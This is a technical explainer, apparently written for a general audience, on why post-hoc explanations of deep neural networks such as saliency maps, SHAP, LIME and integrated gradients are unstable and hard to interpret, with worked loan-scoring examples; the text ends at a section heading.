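# Why explanations of deep neural networks are unstable and hard to interpret

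## What a post-hoc explanation of a neural network is

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set by a training procedure rather than from rules written by a person. Banks use neural networks to score loan applications, and hospitals use them to label scans. The output is a number or a label, with no reason attached. A post-hoc explanation is an account of why the network gave a particular output. A separate procedure produces it afterwards from the trained network and that output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these procedures in the last decade, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of the disagreements between them to mathematical choices that users rarely see.

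Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan to a woman who has missed a payment on one debt and defaulted on another. If she asks why, she may want to know which entries on her form counted against her, whether she has grounds to dispute the decision, or what she would have to change to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones as separate aims. A developer at the bank wants to know whether the network treats everyone with a default this way. A clinician using a network to diagnose a patient from a scan wants to know whether the diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, warn that an explanation that gets this wrong could lead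 the clinician to rely on the network for the wrong reasons. The answers to these different questions differ even for a network small enough to work through by hand.

### Layers, parameters and scores

Each number that enters a network is an input feature: an entry on the loan form, say, or the brightness of one pixel in a scan. The first layer forms several weighted sums of the features, adds a constant (a bias) to each, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a layer computes

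$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b).$$

The next layer does the same to h, and so on. A "deep" network has many layers, and the last one produces a score for each possible outcome. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the weights in W and the biases in b, until the scores fit a set of examples. Many image networks use convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the picture. Each filter produces its own grid of numbers, called a feature map.

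A decision is coarser than the score it is based on. The bank refuses when the score passes some threshold, and an image classifier picks the class with the highest score. Most explanation methods work on the score, so they can reflect changes in the score that don't alter the decision.

Suppose we simplify the refused applicant's network to two features. Let x₁ be 1 if she has missed a payment and x₂ be 1 if she has defaulted, and 0 otherwise. One hidden unit computes h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and the refusal score is f = 1 − h. The score is 0 if she has done neither and 1 if she has done either or both. The bank refuses applicants who score above 0.5. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network of this form, outside the loan setting, to show how some explanation methods fail.

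Post-hoc methods explain a neural network without changing it. Much of their appeal is that a bank, for example, can keep its most accurate model and add the explanation later. A model with five parameters doesn't need an explanation method. As *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) puts it, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Researchers call such models interpretable, and they include short decision trees and small scorecards. A model with a simple formula can still be hard to interpret. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) notes that no user can be expected to follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly. Some deep networks have an explanation built in, an approach that *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls intrinsic. Mechanistic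 interpretability, a different line of research, studies what a network's internal components compute.

Most post-hoc methods are also local, meaning they explain one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu for one patient. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Headache may matter for this patient but little across all patients, or the other way round. To help a user judge the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues show local explanations for a small, varied set of cases.

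### The main methods

An attribution gives each feature i a number φᵢ for its part in the score f(x). The oldest recipe for deep networks is the input gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which measures how fast the score changes as feature i moves slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took its absolute value at each pixel (the largest of the values for the colour channels) and drew the result as a saliency map. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it. For the refused applicant, x = (1, 1), the weighted sum inside the ReLU is −1. Nudging either feature leaves it below zero, so the gradient is (0, 0): neither mark on her record appears to matter, although together they are the whole cause of the refusal.

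Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. It estimates how much the feature contributes to the output, while the plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the feature. People who work with linear models have long inspected the product of coefficient and feature value, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents gradient times input as the natural analogue for deep networks. Gradient times input also gives (0, 0) here.

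Their own method, integrated gradients, avoids the zeros by comparing the input with a baseline x′, such as a black image or, for the loan, a clean record. It adds up the gradient along the straight line from one to the other:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The score rises along the first half of the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and then stays flat. Each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each mark receives an attribution of ½. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

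DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also starts from a baseline but replaces the gradient at each unit with a ratio of finite differences. If Δ stands for the difference from the baseline, the contributions to a unit t must satisfy

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

Under the simplest rule for a ReLU, its multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input. In the loan network, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½. Each mark accounts for one unit of the fall in the input, so each again gets ½. A rule like the chain rule of calculus carries the multipliers back through every layer.

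Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present, out of d features in all. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is the average amount that feature i adds over all orders in which the features could arrive. Whichever mark arrives first raises the refusal score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so the average is ½ each. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP defines v(S) as the score the model would give on average if one knew only the features in S. With d features there are 2ᵈ such sets, and for anything but small models or special architectures the software has to estimate.

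The three methods agree on ½ partly by luck. Sundararajan and colleagues give the counterexample f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score to x₁ because it is the smaller feature all along the path, while Shapley values split the score evenly between the two features. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

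LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, never looks inside the network. It switches features off at random, records the scores, and fits a small model g to them, usually a linear one whose coefficients serve as the attribution:

$$\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{m} \pi_x(m)\,\big(f(x_m) - g(m)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here m records which features are on, x_m is the resulting input, Ω penalises complicated models, and the kernel π gives more weight to samples close to the original. If all four on-off combinations of the two marks have equal weight, an unpenalised linear fit with an intercept gives each mark a coefficient of ½. If the kernel is so narrow that the clean record, the most distant sample, has almost no weight, the coefficients are close to 0, because the other three samples all score 1.

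Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score yᶜ over each of the last layer's feature maps Aᵏ, which has Z positions, and use the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The resulting map shows which regions of the image raise the score for the class. The ReLU removes regions that lower the score, since those are likely to belong to another class. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for two widely used networks, and software enlarges it to the size of the image.

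A counterfactual explanation contains no scores for features at all. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, define it as the closest input with a different decision, x + v*, where

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \|v\| \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{decision}(x+v) \neq \mathrm{decision}(x).$$

In practice, a heuristic search finds some nearby input, which may not be the closest. For the refused applicant, the only counterfactual is the clean record. She would still be refused if she cleared only one mark, so an attribution of ½ to each could mislead her into thinking that clearing one would get her halfway to a loan.

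### A linear model with two features

Much of this trouble disappears when the score is linear. For example, a bank might score loan applicants with s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ is income and x₂ is debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and lend when s is above zero. An applicant with $30,000 in income and $30,000 in debt scores −2 and is refused. An applicant with $60,000 in income and $10,000 in debt scores 10 and gets the loan. The gradient is (2, −3) for every applicant, because the rate at which a linear score changes with a feature is that feature's weight.

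Gradient times input does vary, from (6, −9) for the first applicant to (12, −3) for the second, but only because their incomes and debts differ. The SHAP values are equally transparent. If the features are independent, each value is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the distance from the average applicant. With an average income of $40,000 and average debts of $20,000, the first applicant's values are −2 for income and −3 for debt, which lower the score from the average of 3 to −2. (Lundberg and Lee's formula starts from the bias alone, but the values add up to the applicant's score only if one starts from the average score.) Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the same two numbers with the average applicant as baseline. The counterfactual also follows from the weights. For the first applicant, the nearest approval lies just beyond an income of about $33,100 and debts of about $25,400.

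A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient can differ between neighbouring inputs. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ran LIME and SHAP on two classifiers of two-dimensional data, a linear model and a two-layer neural network. The explanations were stable for the linear model but varied considerably between some neighbouring points for the network.

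### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter. For changes to the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure it by the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, over all inputs z within a small distance ε:

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|}{\|x-z\|}.$$

A low ratio means the explanation is stable. In the linear loan model, the ratio is 0 for the gradient and at most 3 for gradient times input. The paper gives no threshold for an acceptable ratio and uses it only to compare methods.

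Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and it is harder to pin down. One measure, infidelity, applies perturbations I to the input and compares the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Lower values are better, but the result depends on which perturbations the test uses. For the refused applicant, removing one mark at a time never changes the score, so the gradient's (0, 0) is correct and (½, ½) is off by ½ each time. Removing both marks at once lowers the score by 1, which (½, ½) predicts correctly, while (0, 0) predicts no change.

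Two other measures test a subset of features offered as the reason. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only that subset remains, and should be small. Comprehensiveness is the drop when that subset is removed, and should be large. If "missed payment" alone is offered as the reason, both drops are 0, which is the best possible result on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse another's ranking of two explanations, and they conclude that whoever picks the measure must justify it by the explanation's purpose. A score may also drop because an input with features removed is unlike anything in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model's training covered.

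Neither property guarantees the other. Suppose a procedure returns the same picture, a bright disc in the middle, for every image and every network. Its ratio is 0 everywhere, so it is perfectly stable, but it gives no information about any network. The gradient of the linear loan model is also constant, but it does give information about the model, because its two numbers would have been different if training had produced different weights.

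*ExSum* (2022) describes the reverse case, a decision tree that splits on its second feature at the root. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches. The tree probably uses different features in each branch, so a correct explanation has to change abruptly between the two inputs. Whether that is desirable depends on the reader's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a developer tracing a fault needs the explanation to include every quirk of the model, whereas someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs the parts that hold across nearby inputs.

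An applicant or a clinician normally sees one explanation of one decision. Three things could have been different while the decision stayed the same:

- The input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph so slightly that the eye can hardly tell. The network labelled both versions a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, and the two saliency maps look remarkably different.
- The method's settings or random draws. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT need a baseline, LIME needs a kernel width, and LIME and most versions of SHAP rely on random samples.
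- The trained model. A second training run can end at other parameter values. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that two sets of values may even compute the same function, and that DeepLIFT can still give them different attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reserves the word "stable" for this case: a ranking of features is stable only if it is the same whichever model the training produced.

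## How millions of parameters make a network hard to summarise

People often put the opacity of neural networks down to their size: a network has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can follow that many numbers. A paper from the Financial Stability Institute, which trains financial supervisors, is among those that make this argument. But a linear model can have a million parameters too. Its score is

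$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{1{,}000{,}000} w_i x_i,$$

and, as in the two-feature loan model, its gradient is the list of weights, the same for every input. The list is long, but each line of it is true on its own, whatever the other features are.

The refused applicant's network has five parameters: two weights and a bias leading into the hidden unit, and a weight and a bias leading out. Its gradient is (1, 1) for someone with a clean record and (0, 0) for her. Its features therefore have no fixed effect, unlike those of the much larger model, so the number of parameters can't be the whole difficulty.

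### Linear pieces

The two applicants get different gradients because the ReLU is on for one and off for the other. For any given input, each ReLU in a network either passes its input through or outputs zero. Let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on in the first hidden layer and a 0 for every unit that is off, and so on up to the last hidden layer, L. If w holds the output weights, the gradient is

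$$\nabla f(x)^\top = w^\top D_L W_L \cdots D_2 W_2\, D_1 W_1.$$

Each entry, when multiplied out, is a sum over all the paths from one feature to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights, or nothing if any unit along it is off. Doubling one first-layer weight may therefore double the contribution of some paths, have no effect, or switch on a later unit and add paths that previously contributed nothing. The weight's effect depends on the other weights and the input.

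As long as no unit switches, the network is an ordinary linear model. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, define a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is linear, and use the number of regions, or pieces, to measure its flexibility. N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so there can be no more than 2ᴺ pieces. With a single hidden layer the limit is much lower. Each unit cuts the input space along one flat boundary, and n units acting on n₀ features can make at most

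$$\sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n}{j}$$

pieces. For 40 units and two features that is 821. Adding width raises the limit only polynomially.

Depth has a much stronger effect, because a layer can map several parts of the input space onto the same region. Whatever the later layers compute on that region then recurs in each of those parts, much as one cut through a folded sheet of paper leaves several cuts when it is unfolded. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example with one input between 0 and 1. Four ReLUs form a zigzag of four straight pieces, each spanning the full output range from 0 to 1. Feeding the zigzag into a second copy of itself gives 16 pieces, and L layers give 4ᴸ. Ten such layers have 40 units, 193 parameters and more than a million pieces, whereas 40 units in a single layer could make at most 41 pieces.

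For networks with L hidden layers of n units each, Montúfar and colleagues prove that some choice of weights reaches at least

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{n_0} \right\rfloor^{n_0(L-1)} \sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n}{j}$$

pieces. Splitting the 40 units with two features into two layers of 20 raises the attainable number from 821 to at least 21,100.

Training doesn't seem to produce anything close to these maximum numbers of pieces. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove that when the weights are random, as they are before training, the average number of pieces along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Each neuron typically adds a few breakpoints instead of multiplying those already there. They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces along lines through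 the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of neurons, dipped, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data. The extreme constructions are also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added modest random noise to the weights of a network with exponentially many teeth, most of the pattern disappeared.

More recent experiments in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) found that the data can occupy even fewer on-off patterns after training than the random-weight theory suggests. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that many pieces of a trained network compute nearly the same linear function as nearby pieces. If so, a summary could merge them with little loss of accuracy.

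A network can have an enormous number of pieces overall even if a line crosses only a modest number of them. Hanin and Rolnick suggest, without proof, that the total may be around the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of features. A network with 200 neurons that takes ten entries from a loan form would then have about 10²³ pieces. Each applicant falls in only one piece, where the gradient describes the network exactly. But if she asks what would have changed the decision, the answer usually lies in another piece, where the gradient is different.

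### Interchangeable units

Many different lists of parameters can also produce the same function, however simple or complicated the network's behaviour is. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, leaves the network's function unchanged. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and in general each gives a different list of parameters for the same function.

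ReLU units can also be rescaled. Since ReLU(ca) = c·ReLU(a) for any positive c, one can double everything that goes into a unit and halve the weights that come out. The loan network could just as well compute

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 2x_1 - 2x_2), \qquad f = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h.$$

Two networks can give every applicant the same score even though the weight on a missed payment is −1 in one and −2 in the other. But in a linear model, two different lists of weights must give different scores to some possible input, so a weight means something by itself.

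An auditor could not read through a network's weights and find the one that represents "missed payment". Methods that depend only on the function the network computes, such as the input gradient or Shapley values, avoid this problem because they give the same answer for every reordering of hidden units and rescaling of weights that preserves the function. Two separately trained networks, however, usually differ in ways that no reordering can undo. A hidden unit can still be studied as a whole, because it keeps its connections and responds to the same inputs when it moves to another position in its layer.

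### What a neuron represents

Hidden units, or neurons, would be a natural place to look for an explanation if each stood for something a person could name, but for several years most researchers thought that few did. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the natural unit of computation in a network but not of human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

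The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three concepts that rarely occur together. It can represent them as three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

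A later ReLU that takes only the first number as input outputs 1 for the first concept and 0 for the other two, so the network loses nothing as long as the concepts don't occur together. The numbers are harder for a person to interpret, because the first one changes with all three concepts and two of the concepts are spread over both numbers. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate models that represent a layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of them active at once.

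In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly through them. In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the circuit first offered as an example of superposition, which he had helped to find. In that circuit a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination back out, so the network wasn't storing the car feature there.

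Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 is the most direct evidence on whether size makes neurons hard to interpret. Changing the architecture, while keeping the model size and training data the same, raised the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range in size were all broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. If parameter count made neurons hard to interpret, the largest versions should have been the hardest.

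The figures for language models are less certain. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as a single function. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They wrote short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model and gave them to a judge model, which could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

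Some of the disagreement with the older work comes from what researchers measure. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

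Even when individual neurons can be interpreted, it can be hard to explain why a model gave one particular output because so many neurons are involved. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the knowledge is spread out but still interpretable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need active for each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in prediction loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, though only 1.4-fold in one.

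A larger network lengthens the list of neurons to be explained, even when each neuron's meaning is clear. The measurement probably overstates how many neurons are needed to explain one answer, because keeping all of a model's predictions nearly intact requires more than that. But even a much shorter list of neurons and their meanings would not show how they combined to produce the output, and an applicant refused credit would still need to connect them to the entries on her form. These studies also all concern image and language models, and neurons in a bank's credit network, trained on columns of income and debt, may not be as easy to name.

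Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes this largely to the need for methods that can detect and investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the shift isn't evidence that complete decomposition is impossible.

### The cost of computing an explanation

Some explanations take too much computation to obtain, even when every neuron in the network is readable. Exact Shapley values are a familiar example. Their formula runs over every subset of the features, and 30 features have 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that scores a thousand subsets a second would need 12 days to explain one prediction with 30 features, and 35 years with 40.

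Each subset can also take a lot of work to evaluate, since someone has to decide what the score means when features are missing. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common choices: fill the gaps from one fixed reference input, average over many reference inputs, or average over inputs that match the known features. The last requires an estimate of how the features vary together, and it agrees with the second only when the features are independent.

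For a linear model with independent features, each Shapley value takes only one multiplication, even if there are a million features. The general case takes much more computation because features interact, so a feature's contribution can be different in every subset of the others. Sampling some of the orders in which features could be added often gives a usable estimate, but with some randomness.

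A person might prefer a short list of features that settle the decision. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, study this request for classifiers Φ with d yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, written as Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks can reproduce. They call a set of features S δ-relevant for an input x if

$$P_y\big(\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \,\big|\, y_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta.$$

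This means that if we fix the features in S and set all the others by coin flips, the decision stays the same with probability at least δ. For the refused applicant and δ = 0.9, fixing either mark alone is enough, because each guarantees a refusal. If no features are fixed, the probability of refusal is only ¾.

The theorem is that for any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PP contains problems that amount to deciding whether more than half of a huge number of cases come out "yes". In an NP^PP problem, checking each candidate answer may itself require solving PP problems. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019)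 notes that researchers assume NP^PP is significantly harder than either class alone.

Checking a given set is easy if some error is allowed. One can flip the coins a few hundred times and count how often the decision stays the same. Wäldchen and colleagues show that 220 trials are enough to tell a δ-relevant set from one that falls short by more than 0.1, with at most a one-in-three chance of error, and more trials reduce that chance. Finding a small set remains hard even with this tolerance. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest size, for any α between 0 and 1. Returning all d features already gets within a factor of d, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than keeping every feature.

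Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. People routinely solve practical instances of NP-hard problems, and a network trained on loan applications may be nothing like the circuits in the proof. The result doesn't establish that the search takes exponential time, but it does mean that any claim that a method can quickly find the smallest set for every network is too strong.

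This kind of hardness also occurs in other models. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that explanation problems such as finding a minimum-cardinality explanation are NP-hard for decision lists, random forests and boosted trees as well as for neural networks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that checking whether a chosen group of features settles the decision for every input is hard even for a single perceptron, which applies a threshold to a linear score.

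The proof hides an old puzzle in the weights. Take yes-or-no features and the score

$$3x_1 + 5x_2 + 9x_3 + \tfrac12 x_4 - 8\tfrac14,$$

with approval above zero. The fourth feature can change the decision only if the others contribute exactly 8. They can, since 3 + 5 = 8, so the first three features don't always settle the matter. If the target were 10 instead of 8, no combination would reach it and the fourth feature would never count. With many features, the question becomes whether any subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given total, which is NP-hard in general, though manageable when the numbers are small. The gradient of this model is there for anyone to read, and it doesn't answer the question.

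### How much a reader can take in

Nobody will read every weight in a million-weight linear model, so explanation methods usually show only a handful of features. Their designers often appeal to the limits of memory. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reported that people can repeat back around seven unrelated items, such as digits, and later estimates are closer to four. But these experiments measure what people can hold in mind with nothing in front of them. A loan officer with a printed scorecard can look back at it, and will group related items such as "two missed payments" and "one default" under a single idea.

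In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to work out the implications of if-then rules about the meals and medicines of fictional aliens. Adding intermediate concepts to keep track of slowed people down more than adding length did. Limiting the number of rules may therefore address only part of what makes an explanation hard to follow.

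People who can follow a model don't necessarily judge it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Each participant saw a model with two or eight features, with its weights either shown or hidden. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But people who could see the weights were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. The participants were lay people recruited online, and the largest model had only eight features, so the experiments don't establish how much detail is too much for a trained credit officer or in an explanation of a deep network.

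## Why a small input change can alter a saliency map

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared two photographs of a bull mastiff. The model gave both the same label with almost the same probability, but their saliency maps were very different. This is possible because a gradient-based map shows the slope of the score, which can change abruptly even where the score hardly changes. Similarly, a hiker who steps over a ridge stays at nearly the same height, but the slope changes from uphill to downhill.

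### A score with one border

Suppose a bank rates each applicant on two risks, x₁ for debts and x₂ for late payments. It takes the larger as its score and refuses anyone above 0.8. A network needs only one ReLU to compute this:

$$S = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

If debts are the larger risk, the ReLU is on, the score is x₁ and the gradient is (1, 0). If late payments are the larger risk, the ReLU is off, the score is x₂ and the gradient is (0, 1). The network's two linear pieces meet along the line x₁ = x₂. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same function, built from four ReLUs, to show that gradient-based explanations are discontinuous on that line.

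Consider two applicants on either side of the border, one at (1.00, 0.99) and one at (0.99, 1.00). Both score exactly 1.00, and the bank refuses both. Their explanations are as follows, with a baseline of (0, 0) for the methods that need one:

| Method | Applicant at (1.00, 0.99) | Applicant at (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
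| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

The first three methods attribute one applicant's rejection entirely to her debts and the other's entirely to her late payments. Shapley values are nearly the same for both applicants. For the first applicant, debts contribute 1.00 if they are added first and 0.01 if they are added second, for an average of 0.505.

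Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio of change in explanation to change in input is 1 for the Shapley values and 100 for the gradient. If the two applicants were ten times closer together but still on opposite sides of the border, the gradient's ratio would be 1,000, and it would keep growing without limit as the distance between them shrank.

The same thing happens at every border in a ReLU network. At a border, the weighted sum a(x) going into some unit passes through zero. If the score changes at rate v with that unit's output, the unit contributes v · ReLU(a) to the score. This contribution approaches zero from both sides of the border, so the score doesn't jump. But the gradient changes by v∇a as soon as the unit switches on, and the size of this change depends on the weights, not on the length of the step across the border. In the bank's network, v is 1 and ∇a is (1, −1), so the gradient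 changes from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

In a large network, one unit switching usually matters much less, because thousands of others don't change. But even a short step can cross many borders. If a line crossed about one border per neuron, as in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, and the borders were evenly spaced, then in a network with 100,000 neurons, a step 1% as long as the line would cross about 1,000 borders.

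Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, but that doesn't smooth out the jump here. Debts are the larger risk at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.00, 0.99), so the whole path lies in one linear piece. In any ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the score. The gradient is then constant along a line from the origin, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline exactly equals gradient times input. Real networks have biases, but *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites theory and experiments showing that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and other common methods behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks.

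A different baseline can remove the jump. From (0, 0.5), the path to the first applicant crosses the border 98% of the way along, and the path to the second never crosses it. The attributions are almost the same, at (0.02, 0.48) and (0, 0.50). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves more generally that with ReLU or max functions, the ratio of change in attribution to change in input may have no upper bound. But if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the score's slope in feature i never exceeds M, the ratio for that feature is at most M + rL/2, where r is the feature's range.

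### Smooth networks

Many recent networks have no sharp borders. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, as the norm in modern designs, although the image network ResNet101 is piecewise linear. In a smooth network the gradient cannot jump, but it can still change fast. For a small perturbation δ,

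$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input changes. For a linear model, H is zero.

The bank's network becomes smooth if softplus replaces its ReLU:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1+e^{\beta a}\right).$$

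The larger β is, the sharper the bend and the more closely it resembles the ReLU. The table shows the gradient with respect to debts for each of the two applicants, the actual difference between these gradients, and the difference given by the first-order rule, with H computed at the first applicant.

| β | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Actual change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
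| 1 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | −0.462 | −0.393 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | −1.000 | −0.001 |

The rule works when the curvature is about the same over the whole step. At β = 1,000, nearly all the curvature lies in a narrow strip around the border, and the first applicant is outside it. In the extreme case of an exact ReLU, H is zero everywhere except on the borders, where it doesn't exist, so the rule always gives a change of zero. This is also a problem when searching for a perturbation that alters a saliency map, because the search uses the direction in which the gradient changes. The usual solution is to search on a softplus copy of the network and then test the result on the original.

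### Many inputs, each changed slightly

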